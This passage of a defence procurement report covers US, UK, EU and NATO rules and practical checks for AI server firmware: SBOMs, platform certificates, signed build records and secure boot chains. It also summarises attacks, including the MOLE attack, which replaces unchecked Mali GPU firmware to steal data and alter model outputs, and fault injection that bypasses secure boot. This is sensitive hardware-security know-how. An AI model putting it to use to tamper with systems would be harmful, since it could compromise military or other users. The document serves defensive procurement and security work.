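These rules bind the programme, but a supplier must follow them only as far as its contract requires. The standard clauses come from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Part 239 covers buying information technology, including for national security systems, according to the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*. The security clauses are now in Part 240. Older contracts cite Subpart 204.73 for the main cybersecurity rules, but the department has moved those rules to section 240.370 with only minor changes, according to the law firm MSLaw.

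Part 240 covers firmware most directly in its section on supply chain risk, which applies to national security systems and counts firmware as information technology. The risk is that an adversary may sabotage a system or add unwanted functions to it at any stage from design to maintenance. The department can respond by excluding a supplier or refusing a subcontractor.

This power belongs to the secretaries of the department and of the military services, who can delegate it only to their most senior acquisition officials. To use it, these officials must have an intelligence risk assessment, conclude in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. That process is too slow for a programme manager who has doubts about a power supply's firmware. The related contract clause, 252.239-7018, requires the supplier to mitigate supply chain risk but sets no technical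 test.

Section 240.373 is less conspicuous but more useful. In the Department of War's June 2026 wording, the office that wants the equipment must give the contracting officer specifications that meet the department's information security requirements, along with terms for inspection and acceptance. A programme can require firmware checks in these specifications and terms, but the section itself does not require them.

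Another, better-known clause, 252.204-7012, requires contractors to safeguard sensitive unclassified defence information on their own systems and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. They must follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, which mentions firmware in a requirement to keep inventories and baseline configurations. Compliance may help protect a supplier's design files, but it does not show that the server it delivers contains sound firmware.

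The clause also does not apply to purchases of only commercial off-the-shelf items, so an army that buys only an unmodified DGX B300 may have a contract without it. The supply chain risk clause has no such exemption.

### CMMC and its suspension

The US Defense Department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors protect its information. Level 1 covers basic safeguards, and Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of NIST 800-171. Level 3, for the most sensitive work, adds 24 requirements and uses government assessors. CMMC exempts purchases solely of off-the-shelf items.

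Two CMMC Level 3 requirements resemble the controls a military AI buyer wants. Contractors must verify the integrity of critical software with a root of trust or cryptographic signatures. They must also keep a device off their network unless it is known, authenticated or properly configured, and NIST's explanation of that requirement mentions device attestation. But both requirements, like the rest of CMMC, apply to the contractor's own systems.

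On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase II, which was to start on 10 November and would have required many contractors to pass a third-party assessment at Level 2. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said this was partly because compliance cost small businesses too much and there were too few assessors to finish in time (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

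The suspension covers third-party Level 2 assessments, and officials must also remove Level 3 requirements from open solicitations, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). This removes the part of CMMC that came closest to requiring secure boot and attestation. The immediate loss is probably small, because the department had planned to require Level 3 widely only from late 2027.

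During the suspension, programmes may still require self-assessment at Level 1 or 2, and clause 252.204-7012 remains in force. Some contractors still have to meet the suspended requirements, because existing contracts keep them until the next option period or the next scheduled administrative change. On 3 September the department wrote the suspension into Part 240 itself in a third revision, according to *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*, a post by Kiteworks, which sells compliance software.

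A task force had 60 days to review the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the task force received more than 1,100 responses, and that over half of the respondents favoured a pause and some reform. Assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies said the department had yet to resolve this. She also pointed out that CMMC contains nothing on making a manufacturing line resilient. This gap matters because devices often receive their first firmware at the factory. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

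### Sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 defence act

The U.S. National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two provisions on AI security, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Neither mentions firmware, secure boot or attestation.

Section 1512 gave the secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address model tampering and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing and monitoring systems against unauthorised manipulation. Malicious firmware could fall under any of these requirements. But Congress seems to have been thinking mainly about models, since the other listed threats include jailbreaks, hostile instructions in prompts and attacks through saved model files.

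The department also owed the armed services committees a report on its AI security practices by 31 August. It had not delivered the report three weeks before that date, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline.

Section 1513 directs the secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI, then require contractors to follow it by amending the DFARS or taking similar action. The framework must cover tampering by adversaries and supply chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts under section 1512 instead, so anyone drafting a requirement should work from the statute.

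The duty applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host an AI system under an agreement with the department. This clearly includes an integrator that installs a model on an army's server. It probably doesn't include a company that only makes the server, or a network card inside it, unless a future clause extends the duty to subcontractors. The law could therefore leave out the firms that write and sign firmware.

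It is also unclear whether Section 1513 covers hardware. The section applies to an AI system and "all associated components", and its examples include source code, model weights, methods, data and evaluation software, but not hardware. However, Congress also called for physical security and mentioned counterfeit parts, which would make little sense if the framework covered only software, so I think the better reading includes the server and its firmware. A supplier could argue the opposite, and add that Congress wanted the requirements "narrowly tailored" and told the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

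The department had to update Congress on section 1513 by 16 June 2026. *CMMC for AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the framework itself has no deadline. It is unclear whether the department has finished it. The contract rules suggest that the framework did not bind suppliers by the summer, since the June and July revisions of Part 240 do not list section 1513 among the laws and orders they implement. Binding rules could take a long time, because CMMC grew out of a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act and the department completed its rules only in autumn 2025.

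The CMMC suspension complicates this further, because Congress wanted the department to build the framework, as far as feasible, on existing schemes that include CMMC. The suspension does not repeal section 1513, and the department could still put the requirements directly into the DFARS. But the plan no longer includes, at least for now, the third-party assessors who might have checked compliance, so most contractors would probably assess themselves if the framework were released now.

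Programmes cannot currently ask for CMMC Level 3, and this affects the most capable AI systems more than others. Section 1513 calls for these systems to have protection similar to that of national security systems, and Level 3 was the obvious place to add such requirements. For now, a programme that wants firmware controls has to specify them itself.

Other provisions in the act may eventually help. Section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI that includes security requirements. Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, including through the AI supply chain. A buyer may find this guidance useful, but a supplier has to follow it only if the contract includes it.

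### Deadlines in the two presidential memoranda

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, sets policy for AI in national security. Under that policy, no company should be able to disable or materially change these AI systems without the government's approval. A week later, NSPM-12 reorganised the security of national security systems in general. Both memoranda gave officials tasks with deadlines, and all but the last deadline in this table have passed.

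| Task | Due in 2026 | Relevance to firmware |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-12: roadmap and priorities for national security systems | 11 August | Could make firmware a priority for the next year |
| NSPM-11: policy from the CNSS and the budget office on governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Could set duties for every programme, with or without hardware |
| NSPM-12: review of all CNSS policies and of the NSA's binding directives | 10 September | May replace a rule that a programme relies on |
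| NSPM-11: baseline AI security practices | 3 October | Could include secure boot and attestation |
| NSPM-11: standard methods for testing AI systems | 3 October | Could include checks of firmware |
| NSPM-12: withdrawal or revision of outdated CNSS policies | About 9 December | Changes which documents are current |

The baseline security practices are the most promising. NSPM-11 defines AI security as protection across the whole "AI technology stack", which includes chips, servers and accelerators. The officials who write the practices can therefore include firmware, but the memorandum does not require them to.

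NSPM-12 also required the CNSS to request recommended security settings from cloud providers by 10 October. Those settings concern how agencies configure their own cloud services, which run above the provider's firmware.

It is unclear whether the agencies met these deadlines. Some of the results may never be public, because NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex and allows classified test methods. The buyer should ask the programme's security staff, who can see documents that outsiders cannot, for the title, number and date of each policy, and treat a task as unfinished until they can supply these.

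### The semiconductor ban from December 2027

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the fiscal 2023 defence act bars federal agencies from buying electronic products that contain chips from the Chinese contract chipmaker SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban also covers chips from other companies that the US government links to certain foreign governments.

The FAR Council (2026), which writes government-wide federal contracting rules, proposed a rule to carry out the ban and took comments until 20 April 2026. A bidder would have to make a reasonable inquiry into its chips and certify the result. A contractor that later discovered a banned chip would have to report it within 72 hours, although the statute allows up to 60 days. The rule would cover even very small purchases.

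For critical systems, the proposal also covers connected equipment. A ground control station with no banned chips could still be unlawful to buy if it controls a drone that contains one. Similarly, a banned microcontroller in a server's power supply could make the server unlawful to buy, just as a banned GPU could.

The FAR Council lists malicious firmware and hardware backdoors among its reasons for the ban, but the certification concerns only who made the chip, so a permitted chip with altered firmware would pass. Agencies do not have to remove equipment they already own, and they can keep buying spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source have until 23 December 2028. Programmes will therefore use old and new machines together for years, and they should record which ones the ban covers.

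### Britain, the European Union and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence introduced Secure by Design in 2023 to replace its accreditation system. The policy makes the people who run a programme responsible for its cyber risk throughout its life. Two of its seven principles cover the supply chain and through-life management, and both apply well to firmware. But each programme chooses its own controls, so one might require attestation of every GPU while another requires no controls below the operating system.

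Defence Standard 05-138 sets cybersecurity requirements for British defence suppliers that vary with the contract's risk. Like CMMC, it mainly concerns the supplier's own organisation. Hannan-Jones writes that suppliers face different expectations from one ministry contract to the next. This is one consultant's opinion, but it is consistent with a policy that leaves so much to each programme. She wants a common baseline, with software bills of materials and records of origin as standard.

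The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has more specific technical requirements. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, and most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. From that date, manufacturers must protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes, supply security updates and draw up a software bill of materials. Since 11 September 2026 they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Those reports go to public authorities, so an armed force needs its own arrangement to receive the information.

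The act exempts products that a company develops or modifies exclusively for defence or national security, and products specifically designed to process classified information. It still covers an AI server that a company sells unchanged to banks and armies, but probably exempts a version with special firmware for one defence ministry. A ministry that orders a more secure version could therefore lose the ordinary version's legal protections, and would need to write them into the contract.

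The act also makes automatic security updates the default for many products, though users must be able to opt out. A programme that controls its own baseline should opt out before the machine goes into service. The EU's AI Act is less relevant, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

NATO's security policy requires accreditation for systems that handle the alliance's classified information, but many of the detailed technical directives are not public. NATO's published AI strategy lists six principles, including reliability and traceability, but none of them sets a firmware requirement. Member states implement NATO standards nationally, so servers in a multinational unit may meet different national rules.

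An ally that buys AI hardware through the US government's Foreign Military Sales programme gets a contract under American rules. An ally that buys directly from the manufacturer can rely only on its own law and the terms it negotiates. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, was about tracking the location of exported chips, so it would not change this.

### What each instrument requires of firmware

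| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it requires of firmware | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST 800-53, through NSPM-12 | Binding on national security systems | Detection of unauthorised changes | Programme chooses which firmware; start-up checks and attestation are optional in NIST's sets |
| Instruction 8500.01 | Binding; check for a newer edition | A TPM in new computers, where available | No duty to send its records to a verifier |
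| Instruction 5200.44 | Binding; check for a newer edition | Control of quality, configuration and security | No set method or test |
| CNSS Policy 15 | Binding; quantum-resistant algorithms for new purchases from 1 January 2027 | Approved algorithms for signatures | No duty to check signatures |
| DFARS Part 240, supply chain risk | Binding on national security systems | Supplier mitigates risk, including in firmware | No technical test |
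| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Binding, except for purely off-the-shelf purchases | Inventory and baseline for the contractor's own systems | Delivered firmware |
| CMMC Level 3 | Suspended | Integrity checks on the contractor's critical software | Delivered firmware |
| Section 1512 | In force; unclear whether the policy exists | Nothing by name | Focus on models |
| Section 1513 | In force; unclear whether the framework exists | Nothing by name | Hardware makers may fall outside it |
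| NSPM-11 security practices | Ordered; unclear whether issued | Nothing by name | Officials may leave hardware out |
| Section 5949 | Ban starts 23 December 2027; contract rule proposed | Nothing; covers the chip's origin | Altered firmware on a permitted chip |
| UK Secure by Design | Binding on ministry programmes | Management of cyber risk throughout the system's life | Programme chooses the controls |
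| UK Defence Standard 05-138 | Binding where the contract includes it | Security of the supplier's organisation | Delivered firmware |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting in force; most duties from 11 December 2027 | Protection against unauthorised changes, updates, SBOM | Products made or modified only for defence |
| NATO security policy | Binding on systems with NATO classified information | Accreditation of the whole system | No specific firmware rule in public policy |

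## Obtaining supply chain documents that can be verified

Because few rules prescribe firmware controls, a buyer depends heavily on the evidence that comes with the machine. Suppliers often provide a letter in which they state that they develop software securely and use only genuine parts. The letter may be true, but a technician at the receiving depot cannot check it against the server.

A buyer can verify a document if it meets three conditions. The issuer must have signed it, so the buyer can confirm where it came from. It must refer to one machine or one firmware image. It must also state something the buyer can check, such as a drive's serial number or a file's hash. A signed parts list for a whole product line fails the second condition, because it would be the same even if somebody had swapped a machine's drives in a warehouse.

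Even a document that meets all three shows only that the delivery matches what the signer described. If the signer's firmware was already compromised, the delivery will still match that description.

### What Washington now asks of suppliers

In procurement, "attestation" often means a company's signed statement about its own practices, usually called self-attestation, rather than a device's report on its firmware.

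*DoD Commercial-Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Information and Communications Technology Supply Chain Risk Management*, a June 2025 memorandum from the Department of Defense, promises "more robust methods for verifying software security". The memorandum mentions independent assessments and stricter controls through which vendors would show that their build process is secure. Vendors must also document where components came from and ensure that they are genuine.

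The memorandum's list of documents to collect is less demanding. It includes an inventory of hardware and software, device certifications and the supplier's supply chain policy, but nothing on the list has to be signed or tied to a particular machine. For software, a programme can collect either test results or attestations, so self-attestation is still enough.

The White House has since made self-attestation optional across the government. In January 2026 its budget director withdrew the 2022 policy behind the standard self-attestation form, which the Pentagon memorandum had told programmes to follow. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may keep using the form and may write contracts that require a software bill of materials on request. They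 must still keep a complete inventory of their hardware and software.

The White House has not abolished bills of materials, although a supplier may claim that it has. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the rescinded 2022 policy never strictly required them. Whether a supplier must provide one depends on the contract. Some defence programmes are likely to require detailed ones. Greenberg Traurig (2025) advised companies interested in Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, to prepare bills of materials covering individual components throughout the supply chain.

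### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) for firmware lists the programs and libraries in an image, with their versions and suppliers. When researchers announce a flaw in a library, a programme with good SBOMs can search them and find the affected machines the same day, instead of having to ask every vendor and wait for answers.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the NSA and agencies from other countries co-wrote, appeared on 29 July. Its new fields include the author's signature, a hash of each component and the context in which a tool generated the SBOM, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The signature and hashes make an SBOM much easier to verify. But firmware usually arrives as one packed file, and a buyer who cannot unpack it cannot check the hashes of the components inside. The buyer should also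 ask for the hash of the whole image.

Only the company that compiled the code can list its contents with confidence. A server vendor may receive the firmware for a switch chip or a power supply as a compiled binary, and its software bill of materials (SBOM) may then describe that binary in one line. To get the details, the vendor has to persuade its supplier to disclose them, and that supplier may have to persuade its own suppliers.

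Large studies of SBOMs have found serious gaps. *No Edges, No Verdict* (Zięba-Kozarzewski, 2026) examined 78,612 SBOMs from public code repositories. Of those that a program could read, 52.9 per cent omitted the dependencies between components, although the American minimum elements require them. Excluding a single automated project that had produced nearly half the files, the figure was still 42.3 per cent.

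The omission matters because some security software ignores flaws in any component that the main program does not appear to use. In a small test with 18 SBOMs, such software dismissed 5 of 14 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited, including Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a logging library. Whether an SBOM recorded dependencies depended heavily on the tool that produced it and hardly at all on the file format, so a contract that specifies only the format does not solve the main problem of missing dependencies.

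Tools also list different contents for the same product. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six of them on 3,287 public projects. On average, the tools' package lists agreed by only about 8 to 13 per cent, depending on the programming language. A year later, newer versions of the same tools had not closed the gap. Both studies covered public code, not vendors' firmware, so they are only indirect evidence about what a server maker would deliver, but they are still a good reason to check an SBOM before accepting it.

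A buyer can partly check an SBOM by analysing the firmware itself. *RelicBOM* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose team included a researcher from Canada's defence research agency, tested this approach on 1,173 program files whose components were missing from two existing tools' databases. Those two tools and two others identified at most 0.3 per cent of the components. The RelicBOM tool uses a language model to read text left inside a file, then checks each guess against the file's structure. It identified 39.6 per cent, but about a fifth of everything it reported was wrong. Some failures were unavoidable because 198 of the files do not contain the name of the project they came from.

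The researchers also ran RelicBOM on 101 proprietary firmware images from network security appliances and cars. It reported 193 products, 148 of which appeared in neither of the two other tools' results. If such a tool finds a component that the vendor's SBOM omits, the buyer can ask the vendor about it. The SBOM may still be incomplete even if the tool finds no omissions. RelicBOM reads only the file format that Linux programs use, which excludes most UEFI modules, and it cannot read encrypted firmware.

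A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists a product's physical parts, which helps a buyer look for banned chips. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) offers standard names and formats, but its use is voluntary. An HBOM describes the product at the time of sale, as SecurityWeek reported, so it needs revising after repairs.

### One server from factory to depot

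A platform certificate is a hardware list for a single machine, signed by the manufacturer. It gives the machine's manufacturer, model and serial number and lists its internal components. The NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) advises buyers to require one for every computer. Most large manufacturers offer them, but some sell them as an optional extra, so buyers may not get one unless they order it.

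The most detailed public procedure is NIST Special Publication 1800-34, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) tried it on laptops and servers from several makers, including a Dell PowerEdge R650 server.

At the factory, Dell assembles the server and collects data on its components. The management controller then creates a key pair and stores the private key in protected hardware. Dell signs a certificate that ties the component list to that key, stores the certificate in the controller and checks it before shipping the server.

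At the depot, technicians keep the new server on an isolated network and start it from their own software, not from its disk. They run Dell's checking tool, which needs no internet connection:

1. The tool checks that the signature on the certificate leads back to Dell.
2. It sends the management controller a challenge that only the holder of the secret key can answer. A genuine certificate copied onto another server fails here.
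3. If either check fails, the tool reports a failure and does not go on to compare components.
4. Otherwise, it reads the components now in the machine, along with the identity of its TPM, and compares them with the certificate.

If someone has swapped or removed a listed part, the tool reports a mismatch and logs what was listed and what it detected. Suppose the listed drive is a Micron and the installed one is a Samsung. Most likely, a reseller changed the drive. In that case the reseller should have issued a delta platform certificate, a signed record of the change, which the NSA wants contracts to require. The technicians ask for the certificate, check the signature and confirm that it names this drive in this server.

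If nobody can explain the mismatch, the NSA advises treating the machine as defective and returning it. A military buyer might want to examine it first, because returning a tampered server means giving up the evidence.

Diamond and colleagues deliberately tested some failure cases. Intel's version of the tools correctly rejected a certificate from another machine, and the system detected a component swap simulated on a virtual machine. But they did not have a team of attackers try to defeat the system, and some of the tools were prototypes. The tests are good evidence that the method catches mix-ups and simple substitutions, but weaker evidence that it would catch a part built by an intelligence service to report the original's serial number.

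Parts that prove their own identity would make that attack much harder. Each Seagate drive in the NIST project did this by answering a challenge with its own key and signing a report of its firmware hashes. Seagate had to supply the correct hashes so that the researchers could check the reported ones against them.

The check can miss changes to AI servers because it covers only the components that the certificate lists. The components that Intel's tool read included the motherboard, processors, memory, drives, power supplies and network devices, but not GPUs. A buyer should therefore ask for a sample certificate from the same model before ordering and check that it lists the GPUs and the switches between them. Even a certificate that covers every part would provide little evidence about firmware, because a genuine drive running altered code still has the right model and serial number.

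Repairs also need planning. After a Dell technician replaces a part, the new component list goes back to Dell for signing, which is awkward for a server on a closed network. On systems that support delta certificates, the owner can issue them itself instead. Dell's *How to Keep Device Trust Close to the Vest* describes an offline version of its certificate for PCs but warns that availability varies by region, so allied buyers should check whether they can get it. The same article predicted that US agencies would soon have to require platform certificates, but the NSA's guide only recommends them and the 2026 White House memorandum does not mention them.

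### Signed build records and custody records

A signed build record describes how source code became a particular firmware image. The vendor's build system records the version of the source code, the tools it used and the hash of the resulting image, then signs the record. SLSA, an open specification for such records, assigns higher levels to build systems that make the records harder to forge. The buyer checks the signature, computes the hash of the delivered file and compares it with the hash in the record. Vendors often sign or repackage firmware after building it, which changes the hash, so the record needs to cover the file as delivered.

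The SolarWinds attack shows the limit of a signed build record. The spies' program replaced a source file while the build was running and put the original back afterwards. A record from that build system could have named the correct source version and carried a genuine signature. A second team that compiled the same source on separate machines would have got a different file. But this test requires access to the source code and a build process that produces an identical file every time, and both are rare with closed firmware. The test is more realistic for open-source controller firmware such as OpenBMC.

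A chain-of-custody record lists who held the machine between the factory and the depot. Each holder signs for the serial number, the date and the numbers on the tamper-evident seals, and the depot compares these with the seals and the carrier's records. If a server spent six days in a warehouse and nobody signed for it, the record shows the gap, but not what a dishonest warehouse worker did. A skilled intruder can also open and replace many seals. The NSA has intercepted network equipment at this stage of delivery. Custody records are therefore most useful alongside a platform certificate and firmware measurements, and they help an investigator decide where to look after a mismatch.

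### Independent firmware reviews

Outside specialists can find flaws that no inventory would reveal. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data centre hardware, launched a programme for such reviews called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) explain the process in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, written for NCC Group, a company that carries out these reviews.

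The vendor gives the reviewers design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The reviewers decide which attacks matter, then work through up to three scopes. Scope 1 looks for flaws that could compromise a single component, and can include reading its source code. Scope 2 examines how components interact. Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply to make the chip skip a check. In one recent Scope 3 review, the team quickly showed that such attacks could plausibly bypass secure boot. Military buyers should ask for Scope 3 on anything an enemy might capture.

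The vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewers test again. They then write a detailed report for the vendor and, if the vendor asks, a short one for publication. Reviewers such as IOActive (*OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services*, 2026) sign the short report digitally, so a buyer can check who issued it. The short report covers one firmware version of one product, and each new release needs another review of what changed.

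SAFE has no pass mark, so "SAFE-reviewed" means only that a competent team did a review. The vendor also decides whether to publish the results, so buyers may never hear about the worst ones. A buyer should ask for the short report on the exact version being delivered, along with the review's scope and any open findings.

In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added SOLID, a set of requirements that reviewers can check a product against. SOLID makes rollback protection mandatory and requires devices to report firmware measurements for attestation, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which also promotes a company's review service. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewers record whether it is still secure. A programme can cite SOLID instead of writing its own requirements, but should closely read what the reviewers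 recorded about any that were missed.

Reviews do find vulnerabilities. NCC Group found 26 when it reviewed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data centre chips, and the developers addressed them before the report came out.

### What makers of AI accelerators disclose

NVIDIA publishes much more about which firmware its products run than about what that firmware contains. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists GPU firmware versions with their compatible drivers and the status of their reference values. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes what its network cards report, including version numbers and hashes of the firmware configuration. A buyer can use this information to identify a firmware release, but not to find out which libraries it contains or whether any of them has a known flaw.

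Outside assessments of accelerators exist too, but they can be narrow. According to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the H100 has passed Level 2 validation under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The validation comes with a public security policy but covers the chip's cryptography, not all of its firmware. A firmware audit can go further, but Microsoft, which helped to introduce SAFE, noted that the assurances from such audits typically stayed with individual data centre companies. An army buying forty servers often cannot demand an audit the way a cloud provider ordering tens of thousands of accelerators can, so it has to rely on what the vendor publishes.

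### The dispute over disclosure

Vendors withhold these documents for two main reasons. An HBOM can reveal a vendor's suppliers and design choices to competitors, and source code reveals far more. Many vendors have also signed confidentiality agreements with their own suppliers that may limit what they can disclose.

The other reason is security. An attacker could use a complete inventory to work out which published flaws to try, and a fleet of identical drones would share all of them. This argument is partly right. RelicBOM missed most of the components in its hardest test, so an accurate list from the vendor would save an attacker a lot of work.

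Secrecy protects firmware less than vendors suggest. Researchers at NVIDIA studied a management controller's firmware without its source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. An enemy could do the same with a captured drone. Running RelicBOM costs less than half a US cent per file. If the vendor withholds the inventory, the programme's staff may know less about the drone than the enemy does.

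The simplest way to meet the vendors' concerns is restricted access, in which the vendor gives the documents only to named people and the programme protects the documents as carefully as the system itself. The programme should hold its own copy, because staff may need to check it as soon as a serious flaw is announced, even if the vendor's office is closed.

The programme can send reviewers with government security clearance to read source code on the vendor's premises. They report their findings to the programme but do not hand over the code. SAFE is a commercial version of this idea, and one of the goals in Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* is to reduce competitive objections to sharing source code. Reviewers chosen and paid by the government are more independent, but they cost more, and an American vendor may be unwilling or legally unable to admit reviewers from an allied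 state.

Escrow is meant to protect the buyer if the vendor goes out of business or stops supporting the product. The vendor deposits its source code and build instructions with a third party, who releases them to the buyer if an event specified in the contract occurs. Deposits are often incomplete, so the third party should build the firmware once and confirm that it matches the delivered version. Even a complete deposit may not be enough, because the hardware will reject the buyer's own build unless the buyer also has a signing key the hardware accepts.

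Because these arrangements are available, the vendors' objections justify limiting who reads the documents, but not withholding them from a programme that has to defend the machine for twenty years. If a supplier still refuses, the programme can recover some of the missing evidence at its own expense.

| Document | Least to accept | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM for firmware | Signed list for the exact version, with the hash of the whole image | Analyse the image independently and record that its contents are partly unknown |
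| HBOM | Parts and chip makers for the model, updated after design changes | Open one machine and list its parts |
| Platform certificate | One for each serial number, covering GPUs and network cards | Record the parts on arrival, which will reveal later swaps but not earlier ones |
| Signed build record | Record that covers the file as delivered | Compare the file's hash with a copy obtained by a separate route |
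| Independent review | Short report on the exact version, with its scope and open findings | Pay for a test without source code |
| Custody record | Signed handovers with dates and seal numbers | Collect the machines from the factory |

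## Specifying secure boot: which code is checked, by whose key, and what happens on failure

A platform certificate describes a machine as it left the factory, while secure boot checks code every time the machine starts. A supplier can meet the requirement "the system shall have secure boot" by doing very little. On a DGX B300, it could turn on UEFI Secure Boot, which checks the operating system's loader, without addressing the firmware of the management controller, drives and GPUs.

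A requirement is testable if it names a piece of code, the component that checks it, the key used for the check and what happens if the check fails. An inspector can then change one byte of that code on a spare machine, restart the machine and see whether the specified result follows.

### From power-on to the operating system

On a server with an Intel processor, start-up runs roughly like this if the manufacturer has enabled every check:

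1. A small separate chip, the external root of trust, checks the start-up code and the management controller's firmware before either runs. Some servers lack this chip.
2. The processor runs a module signed by Intel, part of a scheme called Boot Guard. The module reads a hash of the server maker's public key from one-time fuses and uses that key to check the first block of UEFI code.
3. The first block checks the rest of the UEFI code.
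4. UEFI checks the start-up drivers stored on add-in cards, then the operating system's loader. It looks in the forbidden list first, then in a list of allowed software. As Sarvepalli explains, code that appears in neither list does not run.
5. The loader checks the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can check its own drivers.

In step 2, the server maker also decides whether Boot Guard only records what it finds or shuts the machine down after a failed check. The maker fixes this choice in fuses, so two servers with the same processor can react differently to the same altered firmware. AMD's equivalent can burn the server maker's key into the processor, which then will not start in another maker's board. A depot that moves processors between brands needs to know whether they are locked in this way before it orders spares.

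Stored settings are a weakness of the whole boot sequence because, according to Sarvepalli, UEFI can verify the code of its drivers but not the settings they read. An intruder can change a setting without invalidating any signature, so the specification should define who can change settings and how the machine protects them.

Step 5 often fails because some administrators switch Secure Boot off rather than sign NVIDIA's GPU driver. With Secure Boot on, Linux normally won't load unsigned drivers, so an administrator who compiles the driver has to sign it with a local key. The inspector should test the server with the driver installed and a model running, because it may otherwise pass and then lose the protection when the driver is installed.

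### Inside an NVIDIA GPU

The GPU has its own chain of trust. For the H100, Gu and colleagues describe it as starting with an external root of trust, followed by the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), then the GPU System Processor (GSP), then the Secure Processor (SEC2). On boards that have an external root of trust, it is Microchip's CEC1736 controller. Both this controller and the FSP's read-only code check the FSP's firmware, so an attacker has to defeat two checks at that stage.

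The GSP's firmware comes from the host:

1. NVIDIA's driver takes two images from its own package, a small starter program and the main GSP firmware, and puts them in ordinary system memory.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the starter program's address, hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the starter program out of system memory, checks its signature and lets it run.
4. The starter program copies the main firmware into the GPU's memory and checks it.
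5. The GSP starts running the main firmware.

The copying in steps 3 and 4 has to come before the check. Malware on the host can change system memory at any moment, so if the FSP checked the image there and copied it afterwards, the malware could swap the image after the check and before the copy. A buyer should ask the supplier to confirm that every other component that receives firmware from the host follows the same order.

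The driver supplies the public key along with the signature. The FSP must therefore compare that key with something already fixed in the chip, or an attacker could send a matching pair of his own. The study does not describe this comparison, and several other points remain undocumented:

- The order of the processors comes from an NVIDIA engineer's post on a developer forum, not from a specification.
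- The GSP reportedly starts SEC2, but this happens inside the chip, where outsiders cannot observe it.
- NVIDIA's driver suggests that from the Blackwell generation onwards, SEC2 can also start the GSP. The DGX B300 uses Blackwell GPUs, so the H100's order may not apply to it.
- An NVIDIA conference talk assigns the set-up of the GPU's confidential-computing mode to the FSP, but NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2.
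- In that mode, the researchers could still read non-zero values from 1,042 of about 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control registers. No public document explains what each register does.

The public evidence that the signature checks work is indirect, so a buyer should ask for a direct test, although none of this suggests that the checks fail. In the test, an inspector changes one byte of the GSP firmware in a spare server's driver package and reloads the driver. The GPU should not start, and the server should log the reason. The specification should also say what happens to the other seven GPUs, because a command post may prefer running a slower model to having no model at all.

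### Accelerators that load unchecked firmware

Smaller devices may have no such check. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) examines Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and on small circuit boards. A microcontroller inside the GPU schedules the GPU's work and controls access to its memory. The operating system's driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary folder, /lib/firmware, without a signature check.

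An intruder who controls the kernel can therefore replace the firmware. In an attack called MOLE, researchers did this and copied data out of protected GPU memory at more than 40 megabytes a second. They could also change a model's results while the device appeared to work normally. Secure boot would not have stopped them if they had taken over the kernel after start-up.

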